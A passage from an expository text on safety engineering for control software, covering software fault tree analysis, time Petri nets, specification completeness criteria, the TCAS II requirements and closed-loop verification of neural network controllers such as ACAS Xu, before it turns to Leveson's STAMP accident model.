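1  read(pulse, ok)
2  if ok then
3      last := pulse;  missed := 0
4  else
5      missed := missed + 1
6  end if
7  if last > limit or missed > 3 then
8      sound_alarm
9  end if
```

The dangerous event is that the patient's pulse is above the limit and the program reaches line 9 without sounding the alarm. Working upward:

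1. No alarm sounded, so the condition on line 7 was false. `last` was at or below the limit, and `missed` was three or less.
2. Suppose the reading was good. Then line 3 had just copied `pulse` into `last`, so the reading was at or below the limit. If the sensor is accurate, so was the patient's pulse, which contradicts the assumption. This path is closed.
3. Suppose the reading was bad. Then `last` still held an older value, and line 5 had just raised `missed` to three or less. Nothing here contradicts the assumption, because the patient may have become worse since the last good reading.

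The open path could leave a patient in danger for two minutes without an alarm. If the pulse rises just after a good reading and the next readings all fail, the program stays silent at 30, 60 and 90 seconds and sounds the alarm at 120. The analyst has to ask a doctor whether that delay is acceptable. If the doctor allows only one minute, the 3 on line 7 has to become a 1. Ordinary testing might never lead anyone to ask this question, because two minutes of silence is correct under a specification that calls for an alarm after the fourth missed reading.

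Keeping the path closed also depends on the accuracy of the sensor, which is outside the program. If the sensor can read low without clearing its flag, the path is open again and leads out of the code to the sensor itself. No change to these nine lines would close it, though adding a second sensor might.

Leveson works through the example of a loop that repeats a calculation until two successive answers are close enough. The danger is that the loop runs too many times and the answer comes too late. She considers two possible causes. The first, that the loop counter was already at its maximum before the loop started, is impossible because the program has just set it to zero. The second is an input that makes the answers converge too slowly. She suggests rejecting such inputs while the program is running, or adding sensors to keep them out.

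A proof of correctness uses much the same logic, but it must show that the program finishes and gives the right result for every permitted input, which requires a complete definition of the right result. Software fault tree analysis deals only with unsafe results. If the program above displayed the patient's name wrongly, a proof of correctness should fail, but the fault tree for a missed alarm would not include the line that prints the name. The analyst also stops following a path on reaching a contradiction. Leveson thought that, in the few cases tried by 1986, fault tree analysis took much less work than proving correctness.

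She simplified the comparison by assuming that correct results are safe, reasoning that designers do not intend accidents. Kletz's reactor shows why that assumption is dangerous, but the method does not need it. If analysts start the fault tree from a hazard in the ward or the plant, they can trace a dangerous output back through the code whether or not the specification called for it.

There was very little evidence that any of this worked on real programs. In 1986 Leveson could cite two published examples, each of about 1,000 lines, and she wrote that nobody knew how large a program the method could handle. Cha, her doctoral student, described later work in which Leveson and Harvey examined software that controlled a scientific satellite and found an error that could have destroyed the satellite and that extensive testing had missed. Engineers also applied the method to control software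 for the F-18 and F-16, but most military projects were classified.

The largest trial Cha describes in any detail was on the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, about 6,000 lines of Pascal and Fortran. The analysis took roughly two person-months including training, or around 150 lines a day. The engineers found no errors, but Cha's account doesn't show whether the software had no dangerous errors or the analysis missed them. The work helped the engineers decide which internal states the program should check for while running. Cha reports that they found the method effective and easy to use, but his source for this was Leveson, who had helped them apply it.

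Cha's own contribution was to apply the backward reasoning to a design, before anyone had written the code. The analyst starts with a condition that the outputs must satisfy and works out what each module needs from its inputs to guarantee it. If a module guarantees the condition whatever it receives, the analyst can stop tracing the condition there, but the module is still safety-critical. If no input would let the module guarantee the condition, the design has to change. Otherwise, either the module that supplies the input must guarantee what is needed, or the program must check it while running. The analyst can leave a module out of the safety work only if no condition falls on it. On the ward, the designers would learn early that the module storing the limits is critical and the one drawing the charts is probably not.

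### Time Petri nets

A fault tree handles timing poorly, because it shows which events combine but not how long each takes. Taylor added times to fault trees by assuming known minimum and maximum running times for each section of code, but Leveson thought this might be impractical for programs that do several things at once. Leveson and Stolzy's *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets* instead models the railway crossing as a time Petri net.

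A Petri net consists of places and transitions. A place, drawn as a circle, stands for a condition such as "the gate is up", and a token in it means that the condition holds. A transition, drawn as a bar, stands for an event such as "the gate comes down". Arrows lead to each transition from its input places, which are the conditions it needs, and from the transition to its output places, which are the conditions it brings about. A transition can fire when all its input places hold tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. In a Time Petri net, each transition also has a minimum and a maximum delay before firing.

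The Petri net for the crossing has places for the train (approaching, just before the crossing, in it, or past it), the gate (up or down), the signals, and what the computer has recorded. It includes the train, the gate and the computer in one model, as Leveson wanted. A specification of the program alone could not provide this.

An analyst could in principle list every state the net can reach and look for dangerous ones, but this search can grow exponentially. Twenty conditions that can each be true or false have over a million combinations. Even the single crossing has 30 reachable states once Leveson and Stolzy add one possible failure and a recovery from it.

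They avoided the full list by starting from the hazard. The analyst begins with the state "train in the crossing, gate up" and leaves everything else blank because it doesn't affect the danger. The analyst then runs the net in reverse to find the events that could have led to that state. One is a train entering while the gate is up, so the state just before was "train about to enter, gate up". From there, the gate could also have come down first, which would have been safe. Leveson and Stolzy call this a critical state, a safe state from which one path leads to danger and another does not. The analyst can stop there and change the design so that the gate always comes down before the train enters. It then doesn't matter how the crossing reached the critical state, so the analyst never has to work out most of the 30 states.

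If every way out of a state leads to danger, the analyst keeps working backward through earlier states. If this continues to the starting state, the design has to be thrown out.

An interlock is one way to make the good event happen first. In the net, this is an extra place that receives a token when the gate comes down, and the train needs that token to enter. On the railway, it could be a signal that stops the train until the gate is down. The other way is a time limit. The train's shortest travel time to the crossing must be longer than the computer's longest delay plus the gate's longest falling time. This condition gives the programmers the requirement they needed, directly from the hazard. With the invented figures used earlier, the computer again has 23.3 seconds to order the gate down ahead of a train at 45 m/s.

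After repairing the design, Leveson and Stolzy added failures. They found three that could each bring back the hazard on their own: a train ignores the signal, the gate rises early, or the computer sends a false order to raise it. For the false order, they added a check that lowers the gate whenever the computer has recorded it as down but it is actually up. Using the net, they found that this check would also be triggered when nothing was wrong, because the computer records the gate as down while it is still falling. The check therefore must wait longer than the gate takes to fall. Omitting this delay is an easy mistake to make on paper, and the resulting program could behave oddly every time a train came.

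With this short cut, the analyst may block a dangerous path that could never have happened. Leveson and Stolzy say that this does no harm, but that seems too generous, since an unnecessary interlock delays trains and is one more thing that can break. Their method also treats every hazard as equally likely. Leveson admitted in 1986 that building the net takes real effort and that nobody had yet tried the analysis on a realistic system.

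Farnam Jahanian and Aloysius Mok addressed timing with Real-Time Logic, a formal language for stating when events happen. As Cha explains, the analyst describes the system as events and actions, and a procedure turns this description into formulas and then into arithmetic. The safety condition is also a formula, and checking it against the description has three possible results. Suppose the gate at the crossing is always down 40 seconds after the sensor's signal. If every train takes at least 40 seconds to arrive, the safety condition follows from the description and the system is safe. If every train arrives within 35 seconds, the condition contradicts the description and the system is inherently unsafe. If trains take between 33 and 60 seconds, the description neither implies nor contradicts the condition, so the designers need to add a constraint, such as a speed limit. With only a pass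 or fail result, they could not distinguish a crossing that needs a speed limit from one that can never work.

### Specifications that describe the process

Another way to keep the hazard in view is to write the specification about the physical process. Thompson, Whalen and Heimdahl, in *Requirements Capture*, describe the goal of control software as maintaining certain properties in that process. Taylor contrasted input-output specifications with goal specifications. For the ward, an input-output specification might be "when the pulse signal exceeds 120, switch on the alarm", and a goal specification would be "a nurse reaches the patient within three minutes of the pulse exceeding 120". If the nurses have stopped listening to alarms, the system can meet the first specification and still fail the second. But a programmer cannot implement the goal specification directly, and showing that a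 program meets it requires assumptions about the nurses. A project probably needs both specifications and an argument connecting them, much as in the four-variable model.

A specification about the process can still leave things out. Leveson's group began studying this problem in the mid-1980s, and *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) defined criteria for finding gaps and ambiguities. The criteria cover only behaviour observable from outside the software. Robyn Lutz, who studied the Voyager and Galileo errors, put them into plain English. Her version, *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, starts with how the software responds to out-of-range values and to inputs that never arrive.

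Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, shows how the criteria work on a simple altitude switch. The switch reads three altimeters and turns on another device when the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet. Three of the criteria apply like this:

- Every possible value of every input needs a response. The digital altimeter's signal covers −20 to 2,500 feet, so the specification says that higher values count as 2,500 and lower ones as −20. An airliner at 35,000 feet therefore counts as above the threshold.
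- The software needs a response to silence. If an altimeter sends nothing for two seconds, its last value becomes "obsolete" and the software may not use it. Without this rule, an aircraft whose altimeters all stopped at 2,100 feet would stay at 2,100 feet in the computer's record all the way to the ground.
- The software must not assume that it knows the state of the process when it starts. The altitude begins as "unknown". Suppose a programmer had made it begin as "above the threshold" and someone restarted the switch at 1,000 feet. The first reading would look like a descent through 2,000 feet, and the switch would turn on the device when it should not.

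The same questions show a gap in the nine-line ward program. The backward analysis began with a pulse above the limit, and every step was correct. But if the patient's heart stops and the sensor reports a good reading of zero, no alarm sounds, because zero is not above the limit. An analyst who had asked what the program does with every possible pulse would have had to consider zero, even without knowing any medicine.

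The original list had 26 criteria. By 2000 it had nearly 60, and many of the new ones covered how people interact with computers. Engineers used the criteria as checklists on radar systems and on the Japanese module of the planned space station Freedom, and they became review criteria for medical device inspectors at the US Food and Drug Administration. Leveson reports that experiments on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported their usefulness, but gives no figures for what they found or the hours spent. A University of Washington lecture, *Whence formulae?*, describes the criteria as essentially a checklist, "but a very useful one".

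The engineers told Leveson that the criteria helped them find important flaws but were hard to apply as a checklist, so she built most of them into a specification language. For example, the form for each input has a space for how old its data may become, which the writer must fill in or mark as irrelevant. She caught one of her own mistakes this way. Her first specification of the altitude switch merged two sets of operating modes that had to be separate, because the switch can be inhibited and running normally at the same time.

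A complete specification can still be wrong, and the altitude switch's specification seems to be an example. The switch sends its command only if the altitude was "at or above the threshold" just before it became "below". Suppose all three altimeters stop reporting at 2,020 feet and resume four seconds later at 1,920 feet. By then the recorded altitude has changed to "unknown", so the previous value is not "at or above", and the specification, read literally, leaves the device off. This satisfies the criteria, which require only a defined response, but whether the response is right depends on what the device is for.

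### The TCAS II specification

The best-known test of these ideas on a large system was the requirements specification for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. Leveson and her students wrote the specification while helping the FAA, and *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1994) presents it and the language they developed for it. The specification describes the states that TCAS assigns to its own aircraft and to the others, and the conditions under which each state changes.

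Those conditions were often very complicated, and the group found that ordinary logical notation became hard to read and easy to get wrong. They used tables instead. The altitude switch uses the same kind of table, and this one, slightly simplified, defines when the aircraft counts as below the threshold:

| Condition | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue altimeter valid and below 2,000 feet | T | · | · |
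| First digital altimeter valid and below 2,000 feet | · | T | · |
| Second digital altimeter valid and below 2,000 feet | · | · | T |

The table is true if all the conditions in at least one column hold, and a dot means that a condition does not matter in that column. A pilot could read it after a short explanation and might well object that one altimeter stuck at a low value would override two good ones. This behavior could be sensible for some devices and dangerous for others. A pilot would probably never see the same rule if it were written only in program code.

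Leveson writes in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her 2012 book, that reviewers could learn to read the TCAS notation in a few minutes. She considers this important because she believes experts reading a specification find most of its safety-related errors, more than automated tools and formal proofs do. She gives no figures to support this, and she is not a neutral judge of the language because she helped design it.

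The group took several years to develop the language alongside the specification. One feature of the language, which let parts of the model send each other internal signals, caused so many errors that the group left it out of the next version. Leveson also concedes that someone who knew nothing about TCAS could not learn how it works from the formal specification alone.

### Dependence on the analyst

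All these methods depend on people who know the process, so critics can fairly ask what the methods add to that knowledge. Leveson wrote in 1986 that the success of a fault tree depends heavily on the analyst's ability. Cha called the informality of software fault tree analysis its major weakness and described the method as essentially a structured walk-through of the code. If nobody on the team knows that a reaction needs cooling within a minute, no diagram will supply that fact. Similarly, a Petri net of a crossing won't show that ice can stop the gate from working if it has no place for ice on the gate.

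A diagram can even make matters worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people fault trees of why a car might fail to start, with some branches removed. Both ordinary people and experts largely failed to notice the gaps, although the experts must have known about the missing causes. Fischhoff put this down to an "out of sight, out of mind" effect. Leveson also cites experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none. An incomplete fault tree could therefore leave a team more confident but less safe than if they had just talked the problem through.

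The objection is right, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. Whoever writes "wait 30 seconds" in an ordinary specification also relies on knowledge of trains that the specification leaves out. The backward methods turn some of that hidden knowledge into questions that a particular person can answer. The ward analysis produced a question for a doctor about going two minutes without an alarm, and the altitude switch analysis produced one for whoever knows what the device does. A fault tree can't be started until somebody knows the hazard. The completeness criteria require much less knowledge, because a programmer can ask what happens when an input stops arriving without knowing anything about aircraft. Using the two together is therefore safer than using either alone, as the case of the patient whose heart stopped shows.

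This knowledge also has to remain available after the people who had it leave. In the 2012 chapter, Leveson recommends writing the hazards, the assumptions and the reasons for each decision into the specification, because engineers rarely search through separate volumes of hazard analysis. She also recommends linking every safety constraint to the code that enforces it. For the crossing, the specification would then show the 23.3 seconds next to the 45 m/s it was derived from.

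## Checking the computer and the process together

The speed limit at the invented level crossing took one line of arithmetic to calculate, because the computer acted only once and its action did not affect the train's motion. Most controllers send many commands, and each one changes the next sensor readings. A small error in one command may build up over the next fifty, or later commands may cancel it out.

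An open-loop check covers the computer's outputs for given inputs but ignores how those outputs affect the process. A closed-loop check covers how the computer and the process affect each other over time. Either kind can be a test or a proof. Comparing a driving program's steering with a human driver's on recorded video is an open-loop test, while letting the program drive in a simulator is a closed-loop test.

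### How a closed-loop proof works

A closed-loop proof needs a model of the process, which gives the possible next states for every state and command. It also needs a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The analyst then checks whether any path leads from a starting state to an unsafe one.

Suppose a tank overflows when the water reaches 100 cm (the figures are invented). The level starts between 50 and 60 cm, and the inflow raises it by 3 to 5 cm a second. Once a second, a program reads the level and opens a drain if the reading is 97 cm or more. With the drain open, the level falls by 2 cm a second. The program always follows this rule, so it passes any open-loop check against the rule.

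The analysis then works backward from the overflow. With the drain closed, the water can reach 100 cm within a second from any level of 95 cm or above. The program keeps the drain closed up to 97 cm, so levels between 95 and 97 cm are dangerous. A second earlier, the level could have been between 90 and 94 cm, and repeating this step leads back to the starting range. One such path starts at 60 cm, rises by 5 cm a second and overflows after eight seconds.

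If the program opens the drain at 90 cm instead, the search ends immediately because no safe level leads to an overflow. Water below 90 cm cannot reach 100 cm within a second, and at 90 cm or above the level falls. The tank is therefore safe however long it runs, provided the model is correct.

An analyst can also work forward from the starting range of 50 to 60 cm, which becomes 53 to 65 cm after one second and 56 to 70 cm after two. With several variables, the set of possible states soon becomes complicated in shape, so software tools enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger shape. If the larger shape contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may be able to reach them, or they may lie only in the added region.

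### Neural networks for collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), one member is meant to replace TCAS II, and another, ACAS Xu, gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. The designers calculated a table that scores every possible advisory in every situation. An early version of the table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware (Jia and Rinard, 2021, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes. A neural network is a formula with many numbers that are adjusted during training to make its outputs match a collection of examples. Its output is hard to predict for inputs that fall between those examples.

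These networks became a standard benchmark for proofs about single outputs. One typical property requires the network to switch its advisory from "weak right" to "strong left" when an intruder is between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away, slightly to one side, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the drone. The 2026 edition of the main competition for such proofs still used the 45 networks, with 186 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A proof of the "strong left" property does not show where the drone goes once it turns or what the network advises a second later.

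Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the drone and the intruder never have a near-collision, which means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally while lacking vertical separation. They made the system's task easy by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Once a second, the networks advise the drone to fly straight or to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second).

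### The backward search

Their method builds on Jia and Rinard's idea of rounding a network's inputs to a grid. This makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a checker can run the network on all of them. Jia and Rinard ran a network on all 860,672 points of their grid in under a second. A tool that analysed the inside of the same network took 171 seconds to check one property.

Bak and Tran rounded the state of both aircraft and searched backward:

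1. They divided all possible near-collisions into cells. Only relative positions matter, so they put the intruder at a fixed point flying east. With position steps of 500 feet, speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees, and counting the possible last advisories and whether the aircraft were converging in altitude, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate stays fixed.
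3. That calculation assumes a particular advisory, such as "strong left". They ran the networks on every grid point in the earlier set and kept only the states in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, the aircraft could not reach that cell. If the search arrived at a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), outside the system's range, it had found a complete path from ordinary flight to a near-collision.
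5. They replayed each such path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and searched again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process must end by showing either that the rounded system is safe or that the original system has a near-collision. Proving the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product so that the proof applies to it.

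The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision in the original system. In one case, the system ordered a slow drone to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the turn was too late. Training the networks for a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder was catching up from behind, and the drone was already moving clear of its path when the system ordered a turn that took the drone back into it.

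A third path lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. The intruder's direction from the drone had barely changed, but the number that represented it jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is a strong candidate for the root cause. An engineer who tested one output at a time could miss this problem, since each advisory might look reasonable on its own.

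Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe at those speeds by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near-collision in the original system. The proved range has little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises.

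The proof also doesn't cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran checked for near-collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 500-foot zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The near-collisions they found are still valid because they occurred at the moments checked.

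None of this shows that the ACAS Xu now in development is unsafe, since the networks compress an early prototype. An earlier study of simpler systems inspired by ACAS X also had better results. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advisories were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds.

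### Three hundred million simulations

Developers had previously tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with sensor noise and with manoeuvres drawn from statistics on real flights. The estimated probability of a near-collision was about one in 10,000. But because the simulations included noise, a near-collision could have come from either the noise or the system.

Bak and Tran repeated the exercise under their own ideal assumptions, choosing starting positions and speeds at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the aircraft converging in altitude:

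| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a near-collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 means seven near-collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. A developer who ran one batch would probably have concluded that the system had no problem when altitudes were converging. Failures also occurred in simulation at the same altitude, in about one in 88,000 encounters, but only with fairly slow drones. A speed limit based on those results would have been far too low.

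The original simulations, by contrast, estimated how much the system reduces the risk of collision in realistic traffic. A backward search can't do that because it doesn't account for how often each encounter happens. A system that prevents a thousand collisions and causes one is probably worth having, but someone has to know about the one it causes before they can decide whether to accept it or fix it.

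### Does open-loop accuracy predict good driving?

A backward search on this scale is possible because the collision-avoidance networks take only a few numbers as input. A car that steers from camera images is much harder to check this way, because the model would also have to predict what the camera would record from every position. Developers of driving programs therefore rely mostly on tests, and open-loop tests take the fewest resources. Several studies have measured how well open-loop results predict what happens when the program controls the car.

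Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They compared each model's steering with an expert's on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town it had not seen during training. Among the more accurate half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and trip success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips.

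An average error can hide one large mistake in a bend, and it can also hide the order of small ones. A car travelling at 20 metres a second with its heading one degree off drifts about 35 cm sideways each second, so a steady error takes it 1.7 metres off course in five seconds. If the error alternates between left and right, the car only wobbles, but the average size of the error is the same. Codevilla and colleagues tried to account for this by adding up errors over several steps, and were surprised that it did not improve the correlation with driving performance.

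Changing the recordings worked better. Adding deliberate disturbances to the driving raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding two cameras angled to the sides raised it to 0.77. Expert drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The side cameras give views more like those from a car that has gone off course because of a program's mistakes.

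That study is old, and driving programs have changed a great deal since. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared published results for newer programs. It used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For seven programs, it reported ρ = −0.36 between the error in the planned path and the closed-loop driving score, but the seven pairs of figures printed in the paper give about −0.14. Neither value differs significantly from zero.

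For eight programs, the correlation was much stronger, at 0.90, with a score from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. The score is the product of a mark for avoiding at-fault collisions, a mark for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision.

NAVSIM counts as an open-loop benchmark, but its score includes part of the controlled process. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark takes the program's plan and simulates a simple model of the car following it for four seconds. The score therefore depends on where the car would go and whether it would leave the road or hit something. But the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so if it cuts in sharply, the driver behind doesn't brake or swerve in response. The program also makes only one plan, so it never has to deal with the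 results of its own earlier mistakes.

The NAVSIM score may well predict driving better because it models more of the process, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. The two correlations come from different sets of programs, and the closed-loop tests used different rules for slow driving. The correlation for path error is based on seven programs, and its rough 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so path error could still be a useful predictor. The correlation of 0.90 is based on eight programs, and its interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues also note that the same program's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run, which is more than the gap between some programs ranked next to each other.

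The driving score also measures more than safety, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Of the NAVSIM score's components, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, while the collision mark had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight programs scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so that mark did little to distinguish them. SafeDrive, which had the best collision mark, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because, by their own account, the rules used for these eight programs leave slow driving out of the main score.

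Some evidence also supports open-loop measures. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the driverless car company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one family of models grew. A developer improving a single design may therefore learn a good deal from an open-loop test, but the relationship does not hold across different designs.

### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

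Tools for closed-loop proofs now work on problems well beyond the tank, but those problems are still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. No network had more than 1,000 neurons, the units that make up its layers. The competition for open-loop proofs had 13 tools, and its benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers.

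In the adaptive cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tool must prove that the following car, whose speed is controlled by a small network, keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools solved it in less than four seconds each. The quadrotor problem, which involves a four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, was much harder. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone would reach its target height and stay there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each of six variables to a hundredth of its width, which left one trillionth of the original starting volume.

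The amount of computation grows this fast because every variable multiplies the number of combinations, as every condition does in a Petri net. Twelve variables with 100 steps each give 10²⁴ cells, too many to check one at a time. Even in Bak and Tran's search, halving all the grid steps would raise the number of near-collision cells from 1.27 million to about 40 million. Tools that work forward avoid listing cells, but they lose precision because the enlargement grows with every step. A spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved even though it has only four variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety condition, a speed limit that depends on distance.

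Researchers are trying to bring the open-loop tools' speed to these problems. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) join copies of the network and the process model, one for each time step, into a single calculation that runs on graphics processors. Where the result is too imprecise, their program splits the problem at the step that seems to matter most. They tested it on versions of the competition problems in which time moves in steps, and it proved six of the eight specifications that held. It failed on the quadrotor, as did every other tool they tried on that version. They still call scalability "the central obstacle". *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead combines forward and backward searches to reduce the computation needed.

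Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds. Theorem provers for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches such as a valve opening, can produce proofs that cover unlimited time. In the tank example, a person proves once that the level stays below 95 cm forever if the drain is always open at readings of 90 or more. Any program that follows this rule is then safe, however complicated it is inside, and checking that it follows the rule is an open-loop problem. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies a logic for hybrid systems to neural networks, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a hybrid-systems theorem prover on a network that drives a car. The hard part is then finding a rule that is strict enough to guarantee safety but loose enough for a useful program to follow.

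### When the model is wrong

All these proofs, like the simulations, depend on the model of the process. If the inflow to the real tank can surge to 12 cm a second, a level of 88 cm reaches 100 cm before the program next reads it, and the proof does not apply to that tank.

The competition includes a clear example. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it. A set of neural networks tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a permitted range. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach both gave these results:

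| Initial descent | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

In the second row, both results are correct for the same networks and differ only in an assumption about the pilot. An assumption also changed the result for a pendulum that a network had to keep within certain angles. Three tools proved the pendulum safe with the network updating its command 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, treated the network as acting continuously and found that the pendulum exceeded its limits.

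A false alarm caused by a wrong model is usually easier to detect than a false proof. Engineers can replay a predicted collision in a more detailed simulator, or at low speed on a test track, and see whether it happens. With a proof, they have no predicted event to replay, so they have to check its assumptions one by one.

Engineers can guard against wrong assumptions by assuming less, for example by allowing for any acceleration the pilot might choose instead of just the middle one. But they may then be unable to prove that the system is safe. When Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the bounds on how their aircraft could move, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. They restored the guarantee with changes to the controller, one of which made it issue alerts more readily.

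## Safety as a control problem and the STPA method

A closed-loop proof starts from a list of unsafe states and a description of what the machinery and the people can do. Much of Leveson's later work is about how to produce both. She recalls in *Engineering a Safer World* that she became discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the analyses rested on assumptions that no longer suited the systems people were building.

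The main assumption was that an accident is a chain of events, usually starting with something that breaks. For example, a steel tank corrodes, bursts under pressure and injures someone nearby. An engineer can break this chain by using stainless steel or building a wall around the tank. But stronger parts would not have made the fault rule in Kletz's reactor safe, because the computer was following its program when it held the water valve.

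### Accidents as inadequate control

In 2004, Leveson proposed an alternative accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Each hazard has a matching constraint, such as "aircraft must stay a set distance apart", and an accident happens when the system doesn't enforce that constraint well enough. The cause can be a broken part, but it can also be a wrong instruction, a delay, or two controllers working against each other.

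In 1986 Leveson argued that nobody could judge a computer's output without knowing what the plant was doing. STAMP extends this to everyone and everything that gives commands, including pilots, managers and regulators. For example, a manager's decision to postpone maintenance may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, cost-cutting and political pressure had led the company to remove the refrigeration, put off maintenance and shrink the workforce. Leveson argues that if a worker had not left out a slip disk while washing pipes that day, something else would have set off an accident. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar, less harmful leak the year before gives it some support.

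Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Leveson says that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. The model may be a single number in a thermostat or an air traffic controller's knowledge of the airspace. If the model is wrong, the controller can give a command that would be right in the situation it assumes but is dangerous in the actual one.

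The *STPA Handbook*, a guide by Leveson and John Thomas of MIT, describes a 2012 crash in Moscow in which two models were wrong at once. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The automation therefore treated the aircraft as still flying and kept the thrust reversers stowed, since using them in the air is dangerous. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

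The pilots had a wrong model of the automation as well as of the aircraft. Leveson points out that people who supervise automatic equipment need a model of the equipment and a model of the process it controls, and that poor feedback can make either model wrong. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators ordered a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved when it had not. The indicator was wired to show that the valve had power, not that it had moved.

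The fault rule in Kletz's reactor contained a model in which the plant stops changing when its valves stop moving, although probably nobody thought of it that way. The operators may have had a wrong model too. They went to check a gearbox, which suggests they thought the computer was still controlling the cooling, but Kletz does not describe what they believed.

STAMP could probably describe any accident. Leveson says the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger, which failed to seal a joint, did not adequately control the release of hot gas. The *STPA Handbook* counts culture, insurance and the courts as forms of control. If "control" covers so much, no evidence could disprove the claim that accidents come from inadequate control. Leveson states a more modest hypothesis, that system theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. Testing this requires checking whether system theory helps people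 find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### Does "emergent" mean more than "depends on interactions"?

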